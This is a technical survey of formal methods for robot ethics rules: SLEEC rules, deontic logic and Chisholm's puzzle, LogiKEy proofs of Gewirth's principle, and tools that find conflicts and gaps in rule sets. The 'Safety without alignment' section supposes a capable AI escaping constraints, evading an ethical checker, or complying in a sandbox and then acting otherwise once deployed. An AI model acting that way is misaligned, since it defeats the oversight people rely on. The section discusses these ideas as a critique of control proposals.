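Troquard and colleagues present their program as an implementation of the classical formula. But where the formula has "the user is not dressed", the program has "not d(X)", which is true whenever the program can't prove that the user is dressed. This protects privacy, but the robot may tell a dressed user that the curtains must stay closed because the user is undressed.

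The same program treats a user as calm unless it has evidence of distress. If the distress detector fails, the program refuses an undressed user who is panicking. A rule's author therefore has to choose each condition's default separately, by asking which mistake would be worse.

The home-help robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during that time. If the measure of assent is false both for a conscious person who says no and for an unconscious person who says nothing, the robot delays the call for the unconscious person, who needs it more. Respect for autonomy justifies an exception for people who refuse, so the robot should check for a refusal instead of a lack of assent.

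The SLEEC language can hide these choices because a measure always returns a value. A true-or-false measure has no value for uncertainty, so whoever programs the camera software decides what happens when the picture is unclear, perhaps without having seen the ethical rule. The rule's author could put that decision back in the rule by declaring a scale with the values "dressed", "unclear" and "undressed".

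Answer set programs can distinguish between statements known to be true, statements known to be false, and statements with no evidence either way, because they have a second, strong negation for statements known to be false. In PENG, "the user is not dressed" requires evidence that the user is not dressed, while "there is no evidence that the user is dressed" only requires that such evidence is missing. An author can then write a separate rule telling a robot with no evidence either way to ask the user, who can usually answer briefly.

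## Representing obligation, permission and moral principles

The propositional curtain rule uses separate letters, *o* and *n*, for the duties to open the curtains and to keep them closed, and nothing in the logic connects them. If a set of rules makes both letters true, the formulas are still consistent, and a prover reports no conflict unless somebody adds ¬(o ∧ n). Troquard and colleagues chose this simple treatment deliberately. They think it is enough for rules already worked out in SLEEC form, and they leave more complex norms to logics designed for them.

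A robot that only needs its next instruction can treat "must" as "when this happens, do that". This reading doesn't work when the robot fails to act, because breaking a rule doesn't make the rule false. In ACE, "If a resident asks then the robot opens the curtains" is an if–then statement about what happens. If a resident asks and the curtains stay shut, the facts contradict the rule, and a classical prover can then derive any statement.

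### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In its traditional version, standard deontic logic, O*p* means that it ought to be the case that *p*. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, define the other two operators from it:

- Permission: P*p* is ¬O¬*p*. Something is permissible if there is no obligation to avoid it.
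- Prohibition: F*p* is O¬*p*.

Two axioms and a rule govern O:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)
- Necessitation: every theorem of the logic is also obligatory.

The usual interpretation marks some possible worlds as ideal, and O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world. A duty to open the curtains and a duty not to open them contradict each other by axiom D, so a prover will detect the conflict. The logic has no axiom O*p* → *p*, so "the robot ought to open the curtains and hasn't" is consistent.

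### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a set of four ordinary sentences that this logic can't handle. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, state them roughly as follows:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
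4. Jones doesn't go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises when somebody breaks another duty. In English the four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation is

Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, ¬g

From O(g → t), axiom K lets us derive Og → Ot. Together with Og, this gives Ot. From ¬g → O¬t and ¬g we get O¬t. Axiom D rules out having both Ot and O¬t, so the set is contradictory.

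The two conditional sentences have the operator in different places, and moving it removes the contradiction. But then some of the sentences become redundant:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these |

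Sentence 4 makes g false, so g → Ot and g → O¬t are both true. Similarly, Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement of the form "if Jones doesn't go, then ..." is true there, including "if Jones doesn't go, then he burns the neighbours' house down".

Van der Torre, Parent and Sun, in *Handout Lecture 2*, give a version that puts "necessarily" before both conditionals, with the obligation inside each one. The sentences are consistent and independent of one another. However, the facts still yield O¬t, which combines with Og to give O(g ∧ ¬t). This means Jones ought to turn up unannounced, which sentence 2 was meant to rule out.

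Contrary-to-duty rules cause trouble even without two separate actions like Jones's. One example in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) is a rule that there must be no fence and a second rule that any fence must be white. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from an obligatory state of affairs is also obligatory. A white fence is a fence, so anyone who breaks the first rule by putting up a fence is obliged to have a white fence and therefore to have a fence, which the first rule forbids.

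### Conditional obligation

One solution is an operator that takes two statements. O(p/q) means that *p* ought to be the case given *q*. In system E, a logic of this kind by Lennart Åqvist, worlds are better or worse than one another instead of simply ideal or not. O(p/q) is true if *p* holds in all the best worlds where *q* holds. Chisholm's sentences become Og, O(t/g), O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, and this ranking satisfies them:

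| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Goes and tells them |
| 2 | Stays at home and doesn't tell them |
| 3 | Goes without telling them |
| 4 (worst) | Tells them and stays at home |

In the best world, Jones goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them. His actual world can be the one ranked second, so all four sentences can be true together. They are also independent. For example, if the worlds ranked 2 and 4 swap places, sentence 3 becomes false and the others stay true.

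In system E, however, O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g don't entail O¬t. The unconditional duties are still to go and to tell the neighbours, because that is what happens in the best world. If Jones is staying at home, a program that queries only what he ought to do will therefore get bad advice. The query has to include the condition that he isn't going. Another conditional logic, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, has separate operators for ideal obligations and for actual ones, which depend on the options still open. Once it is too late for the man in the example to go, his actual duty is not to tell the neighbours.

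Benzmüller and colleagues found the same pattern in data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Suppose it also has an agreement with a customer to keep the data if the processing is lawful, and then processes some of it unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, a prover derived a contradiction from these statements within a few milliseconds. It then proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to, and that somebody ought to kill Mary, a person who appears in the example but in none of the rules.

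In system E, a model-finding program found one model that satisfied all the rules, and another in which there was no duty to kill Mary. But in this system too, the answer depends on whether the question assumes that the company processed the data unlawfully. If it does, the company has to erase the data. Otherwise, the same rules yield a duty to keep it, because in the best worlds the company would have processed it lawfully.

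Gupta and colleagues consider such logics needlessly complicated and use an answer set program instead. They treat an obligation as a constraint on acceptable situations, partly to answer the old objection that norms, unlike statements, are neither true nor false. Jones's duty to go becomes

```
ignore_obligation :- not go, not ignore_obligation.
ignore_obligation :- -go.
```

The upper line rejects any situation in which Jones isn't shown to go, unless "ignore_obligation" holds. The lower line establishes "ignore_obligation" if he definitely doesn't go. With the other sentences added, the solver accepts only the situation in which Jones stays at home and tells nobody.

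This approach gives the right advice and runs on existing solvers. But the team uses the same method for a rule against eating with your fingers, which has an exception for asparagus. A guest who eats asparagus by hand has done nothing wrong, whereas Jones has let his neighbours down, yet both programs drop the duty. A robot that should apologise after breaking a rule, but not after using an exception, would need a separate record of which it had done.

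*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) retains a duty after someone has broken it. If a manager doesn't review a budget, she ought not to submit it, but her duty to review it still holds when the reasoner disregards the facts.

### What ACE and SLEEC rules can express

ACE can explicitly mark duties, and word order determines who has them. On the pattern given by Fuchs and colleagues, "A carer must check the medicine" means that a particular carer has the duty, while "It is necessary that a carer checks the medicine" requires only that one carer or another does it.

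Negation is more dangerous. In ordinary English, "The robot should not open the curtains" is a prohibition, O¬p. ACE puts the negation outside the operator, giving ¬Op, which means only that the robot has no duty to open them. A writer can express the prohibition with "may not", which in ACE denies a permission. This amounts to a prohibition if whoever supplies the logic defines permission in the usual way. "Must not" isn't available, because ACE's only negation of "must" is "does not have to".

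| Distinction | ACE | SLEEC rules |
|---|---|---|
| A duty and its fulfilment | Yes, with "must" or "should" | Yes, as a required response |
| Prohibition | "may not" or "cannot" | "not" with a time limit |
| Explicit permission | "may", with no fixed logic | None |
| Conditional obligation, O(p/q) | No, each modal word takes one statement | No, only triggers and conditions |
| Duty after a breach | "if … then … must" | A rule triggered by the breach |

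In the SLEEC language, an author could write that when the curtains open and the user is undressed, the robot must close them within ten seconds. A robot can follow this rule, but the rule doesn't mark the opening as a mistake. An "unless" clause can't do so either, because it changes what the robot has to do, so the robot hasn't broken a duty.

### LogiKEy: one prover for many logics

Researchers don't agree on which deontic logic is best, and writing a new prover for each candidate takes a lot of work. LogiKEy, the method Benzmüller and colleagues used for the data protection example, avoids that work by defining each logic inside higher-order logic, which already has good provers. Quantifiers in higher-order logic can range over properties and functions as well as objects.

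The translation turns each statement into a property of worlds. "Jones goes" becomes the property of being a world in which Jones goes. An operator such as O is then a function that takes properties and returns another one. For system E, O(p/q) becomes

∀w ((q(w) ∧ ∀y (q(y) → w ≽ y)) → p(w))

where w ≽ y means that world *w* is at least as good as world *y*. In words, if *q* is true in a world, and that world is at least as good as every other world where *q* is true, then *p* is true in it as well. This is the definition of conditional obligation given above, written as a formula.

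All of system E takes about thirty lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Users write O(p/q) and needn't see its translation into higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues rely on a proof that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Without that result, a correct proof of the translated formula might not establish anything about the original.

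Work in LogiKEy has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and an application that uses the theory. A problem in one layer can be a reason to change the one below. In the data protection example, the absurd conclusion about Mary was a reason to replace the logic, not the law. The method has limits because higher-order logic is undecidable. When a student embedded a logic of action over time, the model finder could not help because it searches only finite models and that logic needs infinite ones.

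*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) uses LogiKEy to encode the Act's article on prohibited AI systems and some of its contrary-to-duty rules. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses LogiKEy to switch between logics when checking the reasoning of language models. According to *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026), any proof assistant with a strong enough logic could replace Isabelle/HOL.

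### Gewirth's argument in a theorem prover

A moral theory can also go into the middle layer. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. The main steps run as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
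3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same goes for every other agent.

Philosophers have argued for decades about a proof that takes the large step from needing something to having a right to it. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reconstructs the proof in Isabelle/HOL, using an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic. Isabelle/HOL verifies the complete proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

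To make the argument valid, they had to state premises that Gewirth had left implicit or put differently:

- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for an agent.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. (The traditional principle is that "ought" implies "can".)
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.

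Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also define a right. An agent has a right to something if and only if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with it. In the proof, freedom and well-being are necessarily good for the agent, so the agent ought to have them. They ought therefore to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them, which means the agent has a right to them. The last step, from "I" to every agent, depends on the philosopher David Kaplan's special notion of validity for sentences containing words like "I".

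The prover established that the conclusion follows from these premises and definitions. A model finder also showed that the premises don't contradict one another. However, the model it found contains only one individual, so it doesn't show that the premises remain consistent when there is a second agent whose rights could be at stake.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller state that they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory, but their formalization makes it easier to see where to attack it. A sceptic can agree that everyone needs freedom and well-being but deny that what is necessarily good for an agent ought therefore to be the case. That premise takes the argument from facts about what agents need to claims about what ought to happen, and the formalization includes it without proof. The premise about interference is also odd because, read literally, it implies that if an illness makes somebody's well-being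 impossible, some individual must be interfering with it.

### Safety without alignment

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose basing the safety of advanced AI on this kind of argument. They object to alignment, by which they mean training AI systems to follow human values, because people disagree about values and a system may escape outside constraints as it becomes more capable. They expect the system to become more rational too, which should make it safer if any rational agent has to accept Gewirth's principle.

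Kornai had called for a machine-checked version of Gewirth's proof in 2014, and the three authors treat Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work as the answer. As the next step, they propose a sandbox for systems that combine learned components with a theorem prover. These systems could act only by using theorem provers, and their only output would be verified proofs. Developers would set them four series of tasks: understanding formulas, solving word problems, proving mathematical theorems and, finally, moral reasoning. The three authors acknowledge that the moral problems have no generally accepted solutions and that much of the proposal "remains at the level of a research plan".

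The main objection is that a valid proof doesn't show that its premises are true, and doesn't make anyone act on its conclusion. Kornai and colleagues answer the first point only conditionally, saying that the principle binds every human and every AI if we accept Gewirth's argument. They point out that ethicists agree more than surveys of different cultures might suggest, and that many remaining disputes are about which of two principles should take priority. A prover could work out what follows from each ranking, but this would give a set of competing answers rather than a principle that no rational agent can reject.

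Kornai and colleagues take more seriously the question of whether a system would act on what it proves. Hume held that reason is the slave of the passions, and in an AI system the "passions" would be whatever its learned components maximise. Kornai and colleagues don't claim to know how to put reason in charge, but propose trying different arrangements in the sandbox. This is a sensible place to start, but a system that can only produce proofs has few chances to act against its own conclusions. It might prove Gewirth's principle every time in the sandbox and act against it once it controlled a robot. The logic doesn't rule this out, because O*p* doesn't entail *p*, and if it did, the logic couldn't describe a broken duty.

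Benzmüller and colleagues instead propose a separate ethical reasoner that checks each critical action the AI system suggests and decides whether it is acceptable before the system acts. This doesn't depend on the system accepting the argument, but Kornai and colleagues would expect a sufficiently capable system to find a way around the check. Either way, somebody has to connect Gewirth's principle to particular cases. For example, a robot that refuses to open the curtains for an undressed, distressed user may interfere with the user's freedom, but opening them may interfere with the user's well-being. The principle protects both, so the reasoner needs further premises to decide what the robot should do.

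## Checking a set of rules for conflicts and gaps

An author can check a single rule by reading it closely. That isn't enough for a set of rules, because two sensible rules may clash only when events happen in a particular order. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from the home-help robot described earlier, which is called ALMI. Its fall rule requires a call to emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, or forbids one for that time if the person doesn't assent. Its smoke rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. (The paper's table of rules gives the ban as four minutes and its discussion as three. The timeline below uses four.)

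| Minute | Event | Fall rule | Smoke rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and doesn't assent to a call | No call until minute 4 | Not triggered |
| 1 | The smoke alarm goes off | No call | Call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The smoke rule's deadline passes | No call | Broken, unless the robot has called |
| 4 | The ban ends | A call is allowed | Too late |

The robot has to break one of the rules. The same thing happens with any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm comes later, the ban ends before the deadline and the robot can obey both rules.

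Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The robot then has two minutes to call if the alarm goes off one minute after the fall, and one minute if it goes off at the moment of the fall. But the robot can still miss its deadline if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm goes off at minute 0, so the robot must call by minute 2. If it still hasn't called at minute 1½, when the user falls and refuses help, the ban lasts until minute 2½ and the robot misses the deadline. A robot that always called as soon as it was allowed to would avoid this, but the rules don't require it to.

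The shorter ban also has a drawback when there is no smoke, because the robot may call one minute after a conscious person has refused, instead of four. Another solution is to distinguish two kinds of call. Yaman and colleagues suggest this for the dressing robot, which may have to call support after a fall or after a failed attempt at dressing. Someone who refuses an ambulance hasn't refused the fire brigade. If ALMI's rules used separate events for the two calls, they would no longer conflict, and the ban could stay at four minutes.

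### Four kinds of defect

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines conflicts and three other defects that a program can check for.

ALMI's rules have a situational conflict, meaning the robot can reach a situation in which it can no longer obey all the rules, even if it has broken none so far. In a vacuous conflict, a rule can never apply without the robot breaking that rule or another. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, while another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request.

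A rule is redundant if the other rules already guarantee what it requires. Suppose the robot must give a signal as soon as a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule, that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request, adds nothing. If the limit after the signal were 40 minutes, the third rule would not be redundant. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but they can cause inconsistencies later if someone changes one rule and forgets the other.

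A set of rules is insufficient if the robot can obey all of them and still do something people wanted to prevent. The curtain rule alone is insufficient because it doesn't stop the robot from opening the curtains unasked.

A set of rules is over-restrictive if it rules out something the robot is supposed to do. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay with the user for half an hour, even if its designers wanted that. ALMI's fall rule is also over-restrictive, because it delays the call for an unconscious person. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban on calling to people who don't assent but do respond when the robot asks whether they are okay.

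A program can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two defects, it also needs someone to list concerns, which are things the robot must not do, and purposes, which are things it must be able to do.

### Checking rules two at a time

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, a tool that compares rules in pairs. The tool takes a file of events, measures and rules, and translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a language for describing systems that run side by side. In tock-CSP, an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time, such as a second.

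The process for a rule waits for the trigger and then allows only behaviour that satisfies the response. To compare two rules, the tool runs their processes in parallel and gives both the same sensor readings. An event that appears in both rules can happen only if both processes allow it. A model checker called FDR then looks for a deadlock, a point where nothing more can happen and time can't pass.

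Yaman and colleagues tried this on a firefighting drone. When its battery is critically low and the air is below 25°C, the drone must go home within a minute. After it sounds its alarm, it must not go home for five minutes. FDR found a conflict in which the battery becomes critical at 20°C, the alarm sounds 13 tocks later, and the processes deadlock after another 47 tocks. By then sixty seconds have passed, so the battery rule requires the drone to go home at once, but the alarm rule still forbids it. The duty arises before the ban here, as it does when ALMI's smoke alarm goes off before the fall, so by the same definition ALMI's repaired rules still conflict.

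The tool also reports a conflict if time can pass but no event can happen, which can surprise a rule's author. In another example, the drone's battery is low and a person is nearby, so one rule sends the drone home and another makes it sound its alarm. Each rule mentions the other's response in a different exception, and the translation blocks any event that a rule mentions but doesn't currently require. The tool therefore reports a conflict, although most readers of the English rules would say that the drone can do both.

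If two rules don't conflict, SLEEC-TK checks whether either makes the other redundant. It skips pairs with no events in common, so it checked one of the six pairs in a set of four rules for the dressing robot. Even a set of 39 rules has only 741 pairs, and each check is small. However, checking two rules at a time can't find a redundancy that depends on three, such as the one involving the curtain signal. Getir Yaman and colleagues have run the tool on seven specifications with 199 rules in total, but don't report how many problems it found or how long it took.

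SLEEC-TK can also test a model of the robot's software against each rule. Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design that prioritized finishing the current task. When the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four, and the tool returned the sequence of events that led to the delay.

### Checking the whole set at once

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool built by Feng and colleagues, takes in the rules together with any concerns and purposes. It translates them into an extended first-order logic whose quantifiers range over events, each with a time attached. In a simplified notation, the rule about opening the curtains within 30 minutes becomes

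∀r (Request(r) ∧ DressedAt(time(r)) → ∃o (Opening(o) ∧ time(r) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(r) + 30))

In words, for every request made while the user is dressed, the curtains open at some point between the request and 30 minutes later. A solver then looks for a timeline of events that makes a given collection of formulas true. Most of the checks differ only in what the collection contains:

| Defect | Formulas given to the solver | Sign of the defect |
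|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, and "this rule is triggered" | No timeline exists |
| Redundancy | All the other rules, and "this rule is broken" | No timeline exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | All the rules, and the purpose | No timeline exists |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, and the concern | A timeline exists |

A situational conflict is harder to detect because the solver must find a past that breaks no rule but after which every possible future breaks one. The tool looks for a moment when a rule is triggered while other rules already block its response. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it misses conflicts in which no response is directly blocked.

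If a timeline exists, the tool displays it. If none exists, the solver produces a proof, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules the proof used. For a situational conflict, the tool shows the user both the situation and the clashing clauses.

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine case studies, including care robots, a drone that detects tree diseases and a system for checking data-processing agreements, for which the participants had written 233 rules. The tool took less than 50 seconds per case study on a laptop and found:

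- no vacuous conflicts
- 20 situational conflicts
- 8 redundancies
- 2 cases of over-restrictiveness
- 38 cases of insufficiency, plus 6 that the participants dismissed as spurious

Without the spurious cases, these figures from the paper's results table add up to 68, but its abstract gives 62. The count of 40 by Kolyakov and colleagues, mentioned earlier, comes from the same project. Neither paper explains the differences.

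By any of these counts, the tool found problems that the participants had missed when they reviewed the rules together by hand. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 to 33, so it would have been easy to overlook. More than half of the 68 defects were gaps, which a search for contradictions can't find, and 60% of the repairs consisted of adding a rule. The number of gaps found also depends on how many concerns people think to write down, and people may not agree on what counts as a concern. For example, the participants had to discuss whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect their health sensors.

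Feng and colleagues couldn't compare their results numerically with those of the pairwise method because the two methods define conflicts differently. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the drone that had to go home and sound its alarm faced no conflict, because it could do both at once. One tool may therefore find a conflict where the other finds none, even when both work correctly.

### Explaining and repairing the problems

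Kleijwegt and colleagues give an example in which one rule requires a call after a fall and another forbids the call if the emergency is minor. The model checker's output lists the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a string of tocks, but it doesn't explain what went wrong, so most lawyers and ethicists can't do much with it.

Their tool sends this output to a language model along with the rules, their translation and a description of the robot. The language model fills in a template with the conflicting rules, a scenario in which they conflict, the type of error and two suggested repairs. The user then edits the rules and runs the model checker again. In the small trial described earlier, the experts fixed more rules with the language model's help than without it, and ran the checker ten times instead of fourteen.

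The model checker rejects any suggested repair that leaves the conflict in place, but it would accept one that removes the conflict by deleting an important protection, such as ALMI's ban on calls without assent. People therefore still have to judge whether a repair is acceptable.

Kolyakov and colleagues made the reports shorter instead. In their tests, the new version of LEGOS-SLEEC removed more than 80% of the sensor values from reports of situational conflicts because they were irrelevant to the problem. For a gap, it lists the existing rules that mention the same events as the concern. This helped when the list had three rules, but reading a list of nine was little better than reading the whole set. The tool doesn't yet suggest repairs.

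Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, generate the rules from a diagram of goals, so people can trace a conflict back to the values behind it. Their example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient switches to partial monitoring just after the system starts outdoor tracking, one rule forbids the tracking and another requires it within 300 seconds. LEGOS-SLEEC finds the conflict, and the diagram shows that it is between the patient's consent and the goal of monitoring vital signs.

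Silva Junior and colleagues then leave the decision to negotiation, in which safety and certification are fixed but values such as autonomy and privacy can be traded off. That division is debatable here, since a patient who withdraws consent may not consider the withdrawal negotiable.

### Why richer language makes checking harder

SLEEC rules are relatively easy to check, partly because they can express little. They can name events and measures but can't describe relations between people, as in "every carer who visits a resident". The logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann has studied how much harder reasoning becomes as a language gains such constructions. The basic problem is to decide whether a set of sentences can all be true together. A program that can solve it can also test whether a conclusion follows from the sentences, because a conclusion follows if the sentences and its negation can't all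 be true together.

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, classify five fragments of English, which make up all but the last row of this table:

| What the fragment allows | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms, with negated nouns | Some non-artist is not a beekeeper. | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Relative clauses as well | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer. | NP-complete |
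| Syllogisms and transitive verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer. | EXPTIME-complete |
| Relative clauses and transitive verbs | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician. | EXPTIME-complete |
| Some pronouns as well | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him. | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unrestricted pronouns | Every carer who visits a resident who has a daughter calls her. | Undecidable |

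A program can solve the problem quickly and with very little memory for the fragment in the top row. For an NP-complete problem, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For an EXPTIME-complete problem, no such method can exist, because in the worst cases the time must grow exponentially with the length of the text. NEXPTIME-complete problems are at least as hard.

Small changes to the grammar can make the problem much harder. According to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, Pratt-Hartmann and Allan Third showed that adding transitive verbs to ordinary syllogisms keeps the problem solvable in polynomial time. The table's fragment with transitive verbs is much harder because it also allows negated nouns such as "non-artist".

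The effect of pronouns depends on how many things a sentence has to keep track of. The sentence about the artist and the beekeeper needs only two variables:

∃x (Artist(x) ∧ ∀y (Beekeeper(y) ∧ Admires(y, x) → ¬Hates(x, y)))

If "her" in the last row refers to the daughter, that sentence needs a third variable, because it relates the carer to the daughter, and the two are connected only through the resident. In earlier work, Pratt-Hartmann showed that once pronouns can refer back freely like this, the problem is undecidable, as it is for first-order logic as a whole. ACE allows such sentences, so this limit applies to any reasoner for the full language.

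These results are about what sentences mean. *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic* (2008) points out that writing the same content in a different notation doesn't change how hard it is to reason about. The designer of a controlled language can therefore add new wordings for things the language can already express without making the reasoning harder in this sense, but adding a new kind of statement may make it harder.

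The results also describe worst cases. When Madusanka and colleagues generated random sets of sentences, those with few sentences relative to their vocabulary were nearly always consistent, and those with many were nearly always contradictory. The sets that were difficult to check fell in a narrow range between these two. People don't write rules at random, but the running times of LEGOS-SLEEC suggest that practical rule sets can also be much easier to check than the worst case.

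### What a clean result leaves open

A rule that a robot must wait an hour before reporting a fall will pass every check if no other rule mentions reports and nobody has listed prompt help as a purpose. The people who write the rules usually write the concerns and purposes too, so they may overlook the same things in both. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

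A check can also miss a conflict because nobody has specified that two events, such as "LeaveUser" and "StayWithUser", exclude each other. The same problem arose from using separate letters for opening the curtains and keeping them closed. Researchers have used language models to look for such connections, but if the model misses one, the conflict stays hidden. These checks also don't test whether a formal rule means the same as its author's English.

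Rules that don't conflict with one another may still conflict with the rest of the robot's design. Yaman and colleagues found no conflict among the dressing robot's four rules. But an engineer had also required a call for support to go through within a minute of a fall. If the robot had also just abandoned an attempt at dressing, one of the four rules made it wait two minutes for the user to agree to another try before it called support. The team found the problem only when it checked the design as well as the rules.

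All these checks also assume that the sensor readings are correct. ALMI's revised fall rule depends on whether the user responds to the robot's question. Suppose the user is unconscious and the robot mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, but doesn't interpret it as assent. The rule then forbids a call for one minute and doesn't require one after that.

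## Translating ordinary English with language models and checking the result

A set of rules can pass every consistency check even if one of its formulas doesn't mean what the author wrote. This risk is greater when a language model does the translating. Models can handle almost any wording, so authors don't have to learn what "a" means in ACE or which verbs Rimay allows. But a parser rejects a sentence it can't interpret, while a model will usually write a formula anyway, and if that formula is wrong, the mistake is hard to see.

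A language model can translate free English into a logical formula directly, or it can rewrite the sentence in a controlled language and have a fixed parser produce the formula. With the second method, people who don't read formulas can check the controlled sentence, and the parser always turns the same controlled sentence into the same formula.

### Going through a controlled language

NL2ASP is an early tool for the second route. Borroto, Kareem and Ricca (2024), in *Towards Automatic Composition of ASP Programs from Natural Language Specifications*, describe how it rewrites ordinary English in the controlled English of CNL2ASP, the tool behind the nurse rota. CNL2ASP then produces a program for an answer set solver. In their running example, the ban on giving connected nodes the same colour begins "It is prohibited that C1 is equal to C2". Three "whenever" clauses follow: node X has colour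 C1, node Y has colour C2, and an edge runs from X to Y. CNL2ASP turns this into

```
:- C1 = C2, col(X,C1), col(Y,C2), edge(X,Y).
```

The sentence is hardly everyday English, but it matches the constraint, unlike the sentence for the same rule in the paper by Caruso and colleagues.

To train a translator, the team wrote 494 pairs of ordinary and controlled sentences based on 20 existing programs. They generated 641 more pairs from templates and had an OpenAI model rephrase every ordinary sentence five times, for a total of 6,810 pairs. They used these to train T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, and tested it on 21 descriptions of six well-known graph problems. Of the 393 controlled sentences it wrote, 389 were valid, and 19 of the 21 final programs were correct. Both failures came from invalid sentences, which contained errors such as "at most or equal to" instead of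 "less than or equal to". The parser detects these errors, and a person can fix them in seconds.

The team also had GPT-3.5 write the same programs directly. It got 17 of the 21 wrong, and further attempts didn't help. The comparison was uneven, as Borroto and colleagues acknowledge, because T5-small had been trained on exactly this kind of problem and GPT-3.5 had only a one-sentence instruction. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. The experiment shows that even a tiny model can learn to write a controlled language, but it didn't test whether this works better than having a current model write the program directly.

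A language model can also make an existing controlled language more forgiving. *Improving the Diproche CNL through Autoformalization via Large Language Models* (2023) tried this with Diproche, a teaching system that checks beginners' proofs. The resulting language tolerated more variation and mistakes than the usual methods could with reasonable effort. But the paper warns that users of a less controlled language may find it harder to get a feel for what the program will accept, and that the company behind the model may change or withdraw it. If the model changes, a rule that used to be translated correctly could get a different formula. Rule writers can avoid this by keeping the controlled sentence as the official version of the rule and using the model only to help write it.

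### The objection that models will stray

On the second route, a model may write sentences that the controlled language doesn't allow, since that language is itself formal. ACE's parser, for example, is as strict as a programming language's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives some idea of how serious this problem would be. It tested 24 models on proofs in NDL, a formal language small enough to describe in a few pages of instructions. In the basic proof-writing task, only Claude Opus 4.5 made no syntax errors, but for most of the other models, especially the better ones, syntax errors were a minority of the failures.

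Drift is also the easiest kind of mistake to deal with, because the parser rejects the sentence and the model tries again. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), describes systems that prevent drift altogether by restricting the model at each step to continuations that the grammar allows. A predictive editor restricts a human writer in the same way, by offering a menu of allowed continuations.

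A parser can't reject a well-formed sentence that means the wrong thing. In one NDL proof, GPT-5.2 needed to derive B → A from the premise B ↔ A. It wrote a well-formed line that applied the rule for deriving A → B instead, and named the result "B-implies-A".

Controlled English makes such mistakes more likely in one respect, because it looks like a language the model can already write. Suppose a manager writes "Each resident should get a visit from a carer." A model could easily translate this as "A carer visits every resident", which is fine in ordinary English but, under ACE's one-reading rules, means that the same carer visits all the residents. The parser accepts the sentence, and the manager will probably approve it because nothing in it suggests a special meaning. A sentence written by a model therefore needs the parser's paraphrase beside it as much as one written by a person.

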